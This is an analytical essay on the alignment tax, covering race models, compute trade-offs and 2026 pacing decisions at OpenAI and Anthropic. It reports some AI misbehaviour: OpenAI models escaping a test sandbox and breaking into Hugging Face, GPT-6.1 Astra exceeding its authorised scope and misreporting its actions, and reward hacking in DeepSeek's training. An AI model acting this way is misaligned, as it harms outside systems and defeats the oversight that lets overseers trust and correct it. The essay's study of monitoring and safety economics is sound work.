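A company deciding whether to accept an alignment tax will want to know how much the safety work will delay its model, and whether a rival that skips this work could finish first. Economists and AI researchers have built simple economic models of this decision. Most of the numbers in them are assumptions, so these models are better at showing which conditions matter than at forecasting what companies will do.

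### From overhead to delay

A developer that needs more compute than it has can wait, because its resources keep growing. Effective compute is computing power multiplied by the savings from better algorithms and data. If it grows g-fold a year, a method with an overhead factor k becomes affordable after t years, when g^t = k. The delay is therefore

t = ln k / ln g.

With g = 10, an overhead of 1.25 means a delay of 35 days, an overhead of 2 means 110 days, and an overhead of 100 means two years.

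For training, g is probably higher than 10 today. The research group Epoch AI reports in *Trends in AI* (2026) that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. The savings from better software are much less certain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% range from 2 to 50. Multiplying the two rates gives a g of about 50, with a range from 10 to 250. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the same growth in compute but software savings of only two to six times a year, which makes g 10 to 30. The price of using a finished model falls at a different rate, which doesn't determine how soon a developer can train one.

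| Overhead factor k | Delay at g = 10 | Delay at g = 50 | Delay at g = 250 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 35 days | 21 days | 15 days |
| 2 | 110 days | 65 days | 46 days |
| 100 | 24 months | 14 months | 10 months |

The formula covers only the wait for compute. InstructGPT's extra training added less than 2% to GPT-3's compute, a delay of less than two days at g = 50, but Leike estimated that the first version of the whole pipeline took about nine months. Trials on a physical robot also don't get faster as chips improve.

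A developer whose caution adds the same overhead to every model stays the same number of days behind. If caution also slows the growth of effective compute, the gap widens. If a developer's effective compute grows 25-fold a year and a rival's grows 50-fold, the developer falls another two and a half months behind for every year the rival advances. Growth in computing power may also drive much of the software progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates that this progress reduces the compute needed by a factor of only about 2.1 a year, and attributes 88% of the gain (on a logarithmic scale) to changes whose benefit depends on the scale of training. If so, a developer that stopped adding compute would lose most of the software progress too.

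### A race to finish first

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) introduced the basic race model. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, and the team with the best combination of capability and speed wins. The winner avoids disaster with probability s, and a disaster is worth 0 to every team. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to the others, where e is enmity. At e = 1, a team considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

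The model becomes easier to apply if we measure everything in days. Suppose full safety takes D days, half safety takes half as long, and the leader is L days ahead of its only rival. Both teams know this. If the leader chooses safety s, the rival can finish first by choosing slightly less than s − L/D. Winning that way is worth about s − L/D to the rival, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. The rival therefore has no reason to cut corners as long as

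s ≤ L/(De).

If a leader is 30 days ahead of a bitter rival (enmity e = 1), an overhead of 1.25 at g = 50 delays the leader by 21 days, so it can adopt full safety. An overhead of 2 causes a 65-day delay, which limits the leader to a safety level of 46%, or 92% if enmity is 0.5. In this model, a tax is dangerous when the delay it causes is longer than the lead divided by the enmity.

Armstrong and colleagues found that extra teams and extra enmity can both increase the danger. One reason is that more teams usually means a smaller lead. If capabilities are spread at random over a fixed range, the average gap between the best two teams is a third of the range with two teams and a sixth with five. They also found that the danger rises when teams know more about each other. In *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager revise that result. They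 find that teams compete less when they learn they are far apart, but cut more corners when they learn they are close.

*To regulate or not* (2019) treats the overhead as a difference in speed, with careless developers advancing s times as fast as safe ones. If a safe project takes 24 months and s is 1.25, the careless one finishes almost five months earlier. In the earlier table, the same overhead causes a delay of only 21 days because the developer's resources grow 50-fold a year. Race models without such growth can therefore greatly overstate the delay from a given k.

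People also seem to respond to the race itself. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe development and unsafe development, which was faster and paid more. Risk accumulated with unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. Early choices, the opponent's behaviour and fear of falling behind all contributed to unsafe development, so willingness to take risks alone could not explain it. Only the person who took a risk was exposed to it, whereas a real catastrophe could harm everyone.

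### When developers spend the saving on speed

In the race above, a safety method that lowers D always helps. Halving D doubles the safety the leader can adopt, up to the maximum. But in that model, capability matters only for winning. If a more capable system is also worth more, a developer may respond to better safety methods by building something riskier, an effect economists call risk compensation.

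Suppose a developer gains in proportion to the capability C of the system it builds, and avoids disaster with probability e^(−C/S), where S measures the quality of its safety methods. The expected gain is highest at C = S, so a developer with methods twice as good builds a system twice as capable, and its chance of avoiding disaster stays at 37%. The table adds one variation in which technology limits C to 1, and another in which the developer values a world without the new system at 0.5, so it has something to lose.

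| Quality of safety methods S | Chance of avoiding disaster | With C limited to 1 | With 0.5 to lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 37% | 37% | 100% (builds nothing) |
| 1 | 37% | 37% | 61% |
| 2 | 37% | 61% | 47% |
| 4 | 37% | 78% | 42% |

In the last column, better methods make the outcome worse because they lead a cautious developer to go ahead. *Notes on risk compensation* likewise concludes that safety work can backfire if a lab considers life without AI better than a catastrophe, and that it has no effect if the lab considers the two equally bad.

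The limit on C corresponds to the "performance boundary" in Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance*, which describes Trager, Bova and colleagues' model of competing companies. When companies are far from the boundary, they can use a safety breakthrough to take more risk and outcompete each other, which may cancel the whole benefit. Once extra performance is prohibitively expensive, further safety improvements always reduce risk. Small breakthroughs may therefore achieve nothing until the cost of alignment has fallen far enough. A breakthrough can also increase total risk in the model, but only under restrictive assumptions that Modeling Cooperation considers unlikely to hold in practice.

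*Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, finds a similar threshold in races between states. Improvements help sooner when enmity is high, because bitter rivals are already willing to use the riskiest version, so they have less room to become more reckless.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how much of a safety gain might be lost because competing labs respond by moving faster. In the model, three labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of a catastrophe during that time. Both figures come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If safety research became 25% more productive and the labs kept their pace, the chance would fall to 63%. But the labs respond by raising the share of compute they spend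 on capability research from 50% to 61%, so it falls only to 66%. The faster pace cancels about a quarter of the gain, and up to a third for larger improvements.

Cheaper compute can also raise or lower safety. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models performance as proportional to performance compute raised to the power β. Safety, the odds of avoiding disaster, is proportional to safety compute raised to the power α, divided by performance raised to the power θ. Doubling both kinds of compute multiplies safety by 2^(α − θβ). With α = β = 0.5, safety rises by 19% if θ is 0.5 and falls by 16% if θ is 1.5. For identical competitors, making compute more expensive improves safety only if θ is greater than α/β. Nobody has measured θ for frontier AI, so we can't tell from the model which case applies.

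### More competitors and more resources

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that divide limited resources between speed and safety. When more companies share the same total, they spend more of it on speed. Above a critical number of companies, they keep racing even though each expects to be worse off if it succeeds. According to UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, they race because a catastrophe would hurt them whether or not they took part. The effect of extra resources also changes at the critical number. Below it, more resources per company can reduce the risk, because each can spend more on safety as well as speed.

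The effect of adding competitors depends on how a model represents the danger. Polborn (2025), in *Competitively Irresponsible*, found that once there are two competitors, adding more makes the race less reckless. In Gan's race model, labs can also slow down as their number grows if each adds its own fixed hazard, but total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated, which had up to five labs.

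### Taking safety compute from customers or from research

A developer that wants more compute for safety research has to take it from something else. A second paper by Gan, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), compares taking it from customers with taking it from capability research. It uses the same 18-month scenario, but with one lab and a regulator that controls its compute. At the start, 50% of the compute goes to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers. The regulator may reduce the value of the services customers receive over those 18 months by at most 11.5%.

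If customers supply the extra compute at a constant rate, safety's share of compute can rise to 14.8%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 58%. In the model, nearly tripling safety compute makes safety knowledge accumulate only 36% faster, but this cuts the hazard by 43% by the end of the period.

Spending more of the compute early reduces the chance of catastrophe further, to 51%. The best schedule starts with more than a third of compute on safety and returns to 5% halfway through the rise in capability. Knowledge gained early protects against all the later danger, and customers lose less at that stage because the lab has less compute and weaker models to offer them. With a starting risk of 25%, the same approach reduces the chance to 14%.

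The two results are not independent evidence. Total hazard falls by about 49% in both because Gan sets hazard in the lower-risk version to respond to safety research in the same proportion. The size of the effect comes largely from another assumption, that a 12-month pause at the start would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 40%.

Taking a unit of compute for safety from capability research removes 25% more hazard than taking it from customers, because slower progress leaves more time for safety knowledge to build up. But each percentage point taken from capability research also delays the finished system by about three days. If research compute freed up by the system's completion would raise customers' share above 63.5% of all compute, they lose a lot from delay, and it is better to take the safety compute from them now. Otherwise, it is better to take it from capability research.

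At this budget, allowing cuts to research improves the best schedule by less than one percentage point. The option matters more for a lab that spends more on research. Above a research share of 64%, research is the cheaper place to cut, whatever happens afterwards. Gan calculates from Anthropic's accounts that at least 73% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to something other than paying customers. That includes free users and internal use, so the research share could still be below 64%.

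The regulator in this model can also prevent the lab from speeding up. In Gan's race model, by contrast, labs choose their own speed. When a rule requires every lab to put 25% of its compute into safety, they use all the rest for capability research, and the chance of catastrophe is 54%. It would be 4% if the labs also coordinated their speed.

### Reserving costly methods for dangerous tasks

These models apply the tax to everything a developer does. One reply is that a costly method could be reserved for the few tasks where a mistake might be catastrophic. If a share f of tasks gets treatment that costs k times as much, and all tasks are otherwise the same size, the average overhead is

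1 + f(k − 1).

If one task in a thousand gets treatment that costs 100 times as much, the average cost per task rises by about 10%. A developer could therefore pay for several independent checks on those tasks, or for a slower and more transparent model, without raising its total costs by much.

The calculation assumes that the developer can recognise dangerous tasks in advance, but these tasks are so rare that even a good detector will mostly flag harmless ones.

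| Dangerous tasks caught | Harmless tasks flagged | Average overhead | Dangerous tasks left untreated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 1.10 | 0% |
| 90% | 1% | 2.1 | 10% |
| 99% | 5% | 6.0 | 1% |

The robot experiments give some reason for doubt, because they suggest that the share of cases that get special treatment can depend heavily on the detector. The surgical arm's learner failed to predict the violations that occurred, and on the walking robot a different switching rule made the recovery controller take over about eleven times as often.

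Developers can avoid some of this prediction by restricting access. If only a heavily vetted agent can change the code that trains new models or move large sums of money, ordinary agents have to send that work to it. The developer then needs a list of dangerous permissions, which is easier to write than a list of dangerous tasks. This works less well when harm builds up over many ordinary actions, or when an ordinary agent gives the vetted one misleading work to approve.

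The argument is also stronger for using a model than for training one. All tasks share the same weights, so a KL penalty or a limit on updates applies to the whole training run, even if few tasks are dangerous. A developer could train a second model only for dangerous tasks. If that model were the same size and took twice the compute to train safely, total training compute would triple, even if the model handled only one task in a thousand. Adapting a copy of the ordinary model would take much less compute, but the copy might inherit its faults. Neither option makes the ordinary model's own training safer. Costly agents could also supply a small part of its training signal, but the developer would then be relying on their good behaviour to carry over to everything else the model does.

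### When safety pays for itself

Even a developer that cares only about profit has reason to adopt some safety measures. Jensen and colleagues note that θ can be low or negative if the market rewards only safe systems, and give the example of self-driving cars, which few people would buy if they were unsafe. Customers may likewise pay more for a model that makes fewer mistakes in accounting or medicine. They have less reason to pay for measures that protect other people.

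Some design choices improve both safety and performance. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) gives the example of models that write out their reasoning, which makes them more capable and easier to oversee. Such methods have a negative alignment tax, so competitors gain nothing by skipping them.

Liability can make developers pay for the harm they cause others. Suppose a $100 million safety method halves a 2% chance of an accident that would do $20 billion of damage. The method prevents $200 million of expected damage, so a developer that had to pay for the whole accident would buy it. A developer that would go bankrupt after paying $5 billion would save only $50 million in expected payments, so it would not buy the method. Liability therefore gives developers the weakest incentive to prevent the largest disasters, unless insurance or a required reserve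 covers the damage they can't pay for.

A rule that delays all labs equally removes the competitive part of the loss. Based on the figures in Gan's race model, a lab that waits a month alone loses about 2.75% of its expected payoff, mainly because it becomes less likely to win. If all the labs wait together, each loses 0.25%. The 65-day delay from an overhead of 2 would then reduce a lab's expected payoff by about 0.5% instead of 6%. Gan did not measure these losses, and the loss from waiting alone follows from the assumption that racing labs put half of their compute into capability research.

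Voluntary restraint by one lab achieves much less than a common rule in this model. If one of the three labs almost stops capability research, the other two cut their research share only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, compared with 6% if all three follow the same rule. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that rivals slow down in response to a credible commitment, and that this can leave every company better off. But each lab in Gan's model would gain by breaking a shared promise, so a common rule needs a way to detect and penalise cheating.

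## What developers have done

A developer may train without a safe method because it never tried the method, or tried it and found no benefit, rather than because the method needs more data or compute. To attribute the choice to the alignment tax, one needs to know roughly how much extra data and compute the method would have needed, that the developer chose to go without it, and that this extra need was the reason. The developer may state this reason, or its behaviour may reveal it, for instance if it adopts the method as soon as a version that needs less data or compute appears. Very few published cases meet all of these conditions.

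### Who kept the KL penalty and who dropped it

Developers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, often publish their training settings too. Eight reports from 2025 are detailed enough to compare. They cover DeepSeek's R1 and V3.2, Mistral's Magistral, MiniMax's M1, the Allen Institute for AI's Olmo 3, Nvidia's ProRL, Open-Reasoner-Zero (from StepFun and Tsinghua University) and DAPO (from ByteDance and Tsinghua). All eight describe reinforcement learning meant to improve reasoning.

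| Training report | KL penalty | Clipping | Main reasons given |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Kept, but weak | Much looser | Tight clipping discards too much of the training signal |
| DAPO | Dropped | Upper limit raised to 28% | A reasoning model has to move far from its starting point |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | Dropped | Usual 20% | Best results without the penalty; saves compute, memory and tuning |
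| Magistral | Dropped | Upper limit raised to 26–28% | The model drifted anyway; the reference copy wasn't worth its compute |
| ProRL | Kept | Upper limit raised to 40% | Keeps long training runs stable |
| MiniMax-M1 | Dropped | Replaced by CISPO | Clipping removed rare words that matter for reasoning |
| Olmo 3 | Dropped | Upper limit raised | Freer updates, with no sign of instability |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Kept, with a strength that varies by subject | Kept, with an extra rule for outdated answers | Maths sometimes improves with a weak penalty or none |

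Mistral's decision to drop the penalty is the closest example of a developer doing so to save compute. Under the earlier assumption about the time spent generating answers, the penalty's extra forward pass adds about 14% to each update. Mistral named this compute as a reason, but it also found that the model moved far from the reference even with the penalty in place. Because the penalty wasn't holding the model back, the decision doesn't show whether Mistral would have accepted the extra 14% for one that worked.

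The Open-Reasoner-Zero team also counted the saved compute as an advantage, but its training runs went best without the penalty. The other teams that dropped it mostly said it did not help or hindered training. The developers of Skywork-OR1, another open model from 2025, found that late in training the penalty pulled the model back towards its reference and the model's maths scores stopped improving. They trained their released models without the penalty.

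DeepSeek and Nvidia both ran the extra pass through a reference model, but they replaced that reference with a more recent version of the model during training. DeepSeek did this every 400 steps for R1. Updating the reference this way limits how fast the model drifts but not how far it ends up from the original, so it does more to keep training stable than to preserve the original model's behaviour.

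Developers loosened clipping because it slowed learning, not to save compute, since clipping uses almost none. R1 let a token's probability change by up to 1,000% in one batch. The probability could therefore rise to eleven times its old value, and there was effectively no lower limit, because a probability can't fall by more than 100%. MiniMax reported that DAPO's version of clipping needed about twice as many steps as CISPO to reach the same score. This case meets the test because MiniMax knew the overhead, chose against the method and gave its reason. But MiniMax replaced a poorly targeted rule for stable training with a different one, which falls short of abandoning safety.

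Alibaba's Qwen team adopted a stricter limit in 2025. Its method, GSPO, clips whole answers instead of single tokens and discards far more of the data than ordinary clipping does. The team chose it because its large models learned more efficiently with it and their training collapsed less often. Developers seem to pick whichever limit, strict or loose, gives the best learning.

These decisions are weak evidence about safety, because most of the rewards came from maths and coding problems with checkable answers. A model has fewer ways to fool a program that checks a sum than to fool another model that predicts human preferences. DeepSeek found that using preference scores for too long could lead to reward hacking, so it limited them to the last 400 of 1,700 steps for R1, a precaution that needed no extra compute.

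### A safeguard with a published price

OpenAI has given a figure for one of its safeguards. In July 2026, OpenAI models taking a hacking test escaped their closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the monitoring that the company then required whenever its more capable models use tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations.

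1. Small detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token it writes.
2. If a detector finds something suspicious, automated investigators examine the model's actions and reasoning.
3. If they find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system alerts staff.
4. The staff should pause the run unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

OpenAI estimates that its safety monitoring adds roughly 20% to the inference compute of the work it monitors. The figure does not cover OpenAI's other work, although Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, calls it "a fifth of the machine". If generating answers takes four-sevenths of a training run's compute, monitoring all of that generation adds about 11% to the run. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* points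 out that the company did not say how much of its work it monitors, so the effect on its total compute is unknown. A spokesperson said that customers would not be charged for the monitoring.

OpenAI accepted a known overhead of this size for monitoring while its rivals had no obligation to do the same. This is a useful test of whether a leading developer will accept such an overhead, though the monitoring isn't a conservative learning method because it doesn't limit how a model learns.

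OpenAI did so only after a serious failure. The model that escaped had no monitoring because, according to chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated the model's abilities. Cost probably played a part too. If monitoring were free, OpenAI would have had little reason to reserve it for the runs it considered most dangerous. The breach shows the weakness of that approach, which depends on recognising dangerous runs in advance.

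### Two weeks, six weeks and a shelved model

Caution also delays development. After the breach, OpenAI stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools with internet access, then restored these uses gradually. It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. On 18 August its largest planned run was still on hold, and the company wrote that the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Fortune (2026) reported that this was the first time OpenAI had paused any part of development over safety.

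Separately, on 7 August OpenAI decided that Astra, then unreleased, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability, meaning that it could find and exploit serious flaws in well-defended systems on its own. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that OpenAI could be the first leading lab to commit to slowing one of its own models for such a reason. The delay was short, and by early September OpenAI had begun to roll out GPT-6 Astra with the Critical rating (Fortune, 2026).

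OpenAI then shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to put into ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October (CNA, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, 2026). The new version was more persistent at finishing tasks. But it did worse than its predecessor on a test of staying within the scope its user had authorised and another of reporting its own actions (Kanchwala, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, 2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" (quoted in Beaumont, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, 2026).

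Anthropic's largest published delay came in November, when it put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said the time would go mainly into protecting the model's weights from theft and improving its alignment. No incident had prompted the decision. He called six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

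As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Amodei sees the wait as a small first step towards a speed limit on AI that improves itself.

### How much a delay costs

These costs come from company decisions and don't measure the overhead of any learning algorithm. Anthropic's next model may need the same amount of data and compute in January as it would have needed in November. GPT-6.1 Astra is a different case because OpenAI had already used the compute when it gave up the product.

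Waiting and using extra compute can still be compared by the delay each causes. If a developer's effective compute grows 50-fold a year, Anthropic's six-week wait is as long as the delay from a method that needs about 1.57 times the training compute. At tenfold growth, the equivalent factor is 1.30. OpenAI's two-week pause corresponds to about 1.16 at the faster rate and 1.09 at the slower one. Taken at face value, these figures make the KL penalty's 14% overhead look small beside the delay Anthropic accepted, which is another reason to think that developers dropped the penalty mainly because they saw little benefit.

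The face value may be far too high. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group whose 18-month scenario Gan used, has modelled both of Anthropic's measures. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that the pretraining delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, although the group thinks its model slightly underestimates the effect. Anthropic continues its research during the delay, so it can apply better methods when the big run starts.

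If Anthropic itself also falls about 2 to 3 days behind, the equivalent overhead factor is only 1.02 to 1.03 at 50-fold growth. The company's commercial loss could be larger, because customers might choose a rival's newer model during the six weeks. Nobody has published an estimate of that loss.

The shorter wait could matter more because it would apply to one model after another. If Anthropic kept up a 14-day wait throughout the period in which AI speeds up its own development, Lifland expects it would delay full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks and automation of nearly all office work by about four. For the 60-to-90-day wait that Amodei proposes for legislation, the expected delays are about two months for AI research and three and a half to five months for office work. These forecasts have wide ranges, but they suggest that a rule about how a company may use a finished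 model can slow progress more than a longer postponement of a single training run.

Some readers doubted that the six-week delay was a sacrifice. In a comment on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a user called Archimedes asked whether Anthropic had just finished one round of pretraining and would spend the time and compute on later stages of training, as it might have done anyway. Another commenter, Roger Dearnaley, replied to such doubts by pointing to other sacrifices in the essay, including moving many researchers from capability work to alignment and safety. An outsider would need Anthropic's original training schedule to settle the question.

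### Safety policies and the race

Anthropic's change to its safety policy is the clearest published case of a company giving up a safety commitment for competitive reasons. Anthropic had promised to pause training powerful models if their capabilities outgrew its ability to control them. In February 2026 it withdrew that promise in a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, as Axios noted in its report on Astra. Anthropic said that if one developer paused to implement safety measures while others carried on, the world could end up less safe.

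Anthropic's choice and its reason are on record, but nobody can say what overhead it was unwilling to accept, because the promise it gave up concerned a future pause of unknown length. Besides pointing to its own losses, Anthropic claims that less careful developers would set the pace if it weren't at the frontier. An outsider can't easily separate that motive from the commercial one, because both lead to the same decision.

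The 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development once a model reaches the Critical level, whether or not the company plans to release it. But it lets OpenAI relax its requirements if a rival releases a comparably dangerous system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would have to announce the change and remain more protective than the rival.

In August 2026, after its own models had broken into another company's systems, OpenAI announced that it would revise the framework, much of which dated from 2023. The changes it described added requirements, such as wider monitoring and stronger isolation for programs that a model writes. Within the previous six months, another leading developer had loosened a safety commitment, citing its competitors.

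In the month OpenAI slowed down, Anthropic argued in a 186-page risk report that its safeguards were good enough for it to continue without a pause, according to The Next Web. Anthropic's own delay came three months later. Economic models of the race predict that rivals will slow down somewhat in response to a credible commitment, but two companies over a few months provide too little evidence to test this.

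Executives and staff at both companies describe the pressure openly. Amodei writes that a commercial "race to the bottom" is very real, and that Anthropic has several times given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission. He considers a general halt infeasible and undesirable. In July, more than a thousand employees of AI companies signed a letter asking for government help to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as quoted in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that one signatory, OpenAI's Leo Gao, argued that survival depends on coordinating a slowdown.

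OpenAI and its leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman made a similar case in November in *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposes shared safety standards that developers would have to meet before building more capable systems. According to ai-today.org's *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the post argues that a lab holding back alone can lose ground, and describes OpenAI's own pause as a competitive disadvantage.

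Statements like these show that executives worry about falling behind, but they are weaker evidence than a decision, because a company that wants rules for the whole industry has a reason to stress how much caution disadvantages it. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the temporary slowdowns were a good first step, but that the industry needs predictable pacing that outsiders can verify rather than ad hoc decisions. Without such pacing, each company has to guess whether its rivals have slowed down too.

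Developers have financial incentives to move quickly. Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that companies will spend more than $7 trillion on scaling AI over five years. Mills also notes that labs entering the stock market need ever better models to justify their valuations. Yet Anthropic announced its delay less than two weeks after its shares began trading. Andrew Freedman of the AI safety group Fathom thought OpenAI's slowdown looked genuine, but expected its length to depend on market pressure and on how hard alignment is to verify.

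### Other explanations for caution

A developer may accept a delay because the unsafe model would be a worse product. GPT-6.1 Astra exceeded its instructions and misreported what it did, which businesses don't want from an agent working in their accounts or code. OpenAI could have shelved the model for commercial reasons alone, so the decision is weak evidence of whether the company would pay for a safeguard that mainly protects people who aren't its customers. The monitoring of internal research is better evidence, although OpenAI also had its own reputation to protect and legal liability to limit.

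Safety can also help with recruitment. Amodei says that Anthropic asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic. He says those companies usually take much more interest in the practice after a few such messages. If he is right, a safety method can offset some of the resources it requires by attracting scarce researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but suspects that some candidates name a practice to fit in at Anthropic, which would lead rivals to overestimate its importance. Mowshowitz also judges that Anthropic sometimes, but not always, does the right thing when that would set it back in the near term.

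The leading labs might also gain from going slower. Thompson (2026), in *Frontier Overhangs*, believes their concern about safety is sincere but argues that a slower pace would solve several business problems for them. Models have outpaced other parts of the industry, and a slowdown would give the labs time to close the gaps. A shortage of computing power could make a slowdown more attractive. When Altman raised the idea of a joint pause with rivals in September, OpenAI was so short of compute that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 Pro plan (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*). For a company in that position, pausing a training run frees compute to serve paying customers, and the added revenue offsets part of the cost of the pause.

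Other observers also doubt Anthropic's sincerity. When the company suggested a global mechanism for slowing AI in June 2026, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that he did not think it was a genuine call to slow down and that Amodei wanted to keep going at full speed (*Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*). The later six-week delay is some evidence against this view, but much weaker evidence if it set Anthropic back by only a few days.

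Some delays start with a government request. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the US government asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 and approved access customer by customer. A developer that expects such requests may slow down voluntarily to avoid them, and its announcement would look the same as one made out of concern for safety.

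The detailed reports on KL penalties and clipping come mostly from developers of open-weight models, while Anthropic, OpenAI and Google publish few of their training settings. Outsiders can't tell which conservative methods these companies tested or rejected, or what overhead they measured. A company also gets some public credit for a pause, but it has strong reason not to disclose that it dropped a safety method to save compute. The published cases therefore probably make developers look more willing to accept delays and extra compute for safety than they are.
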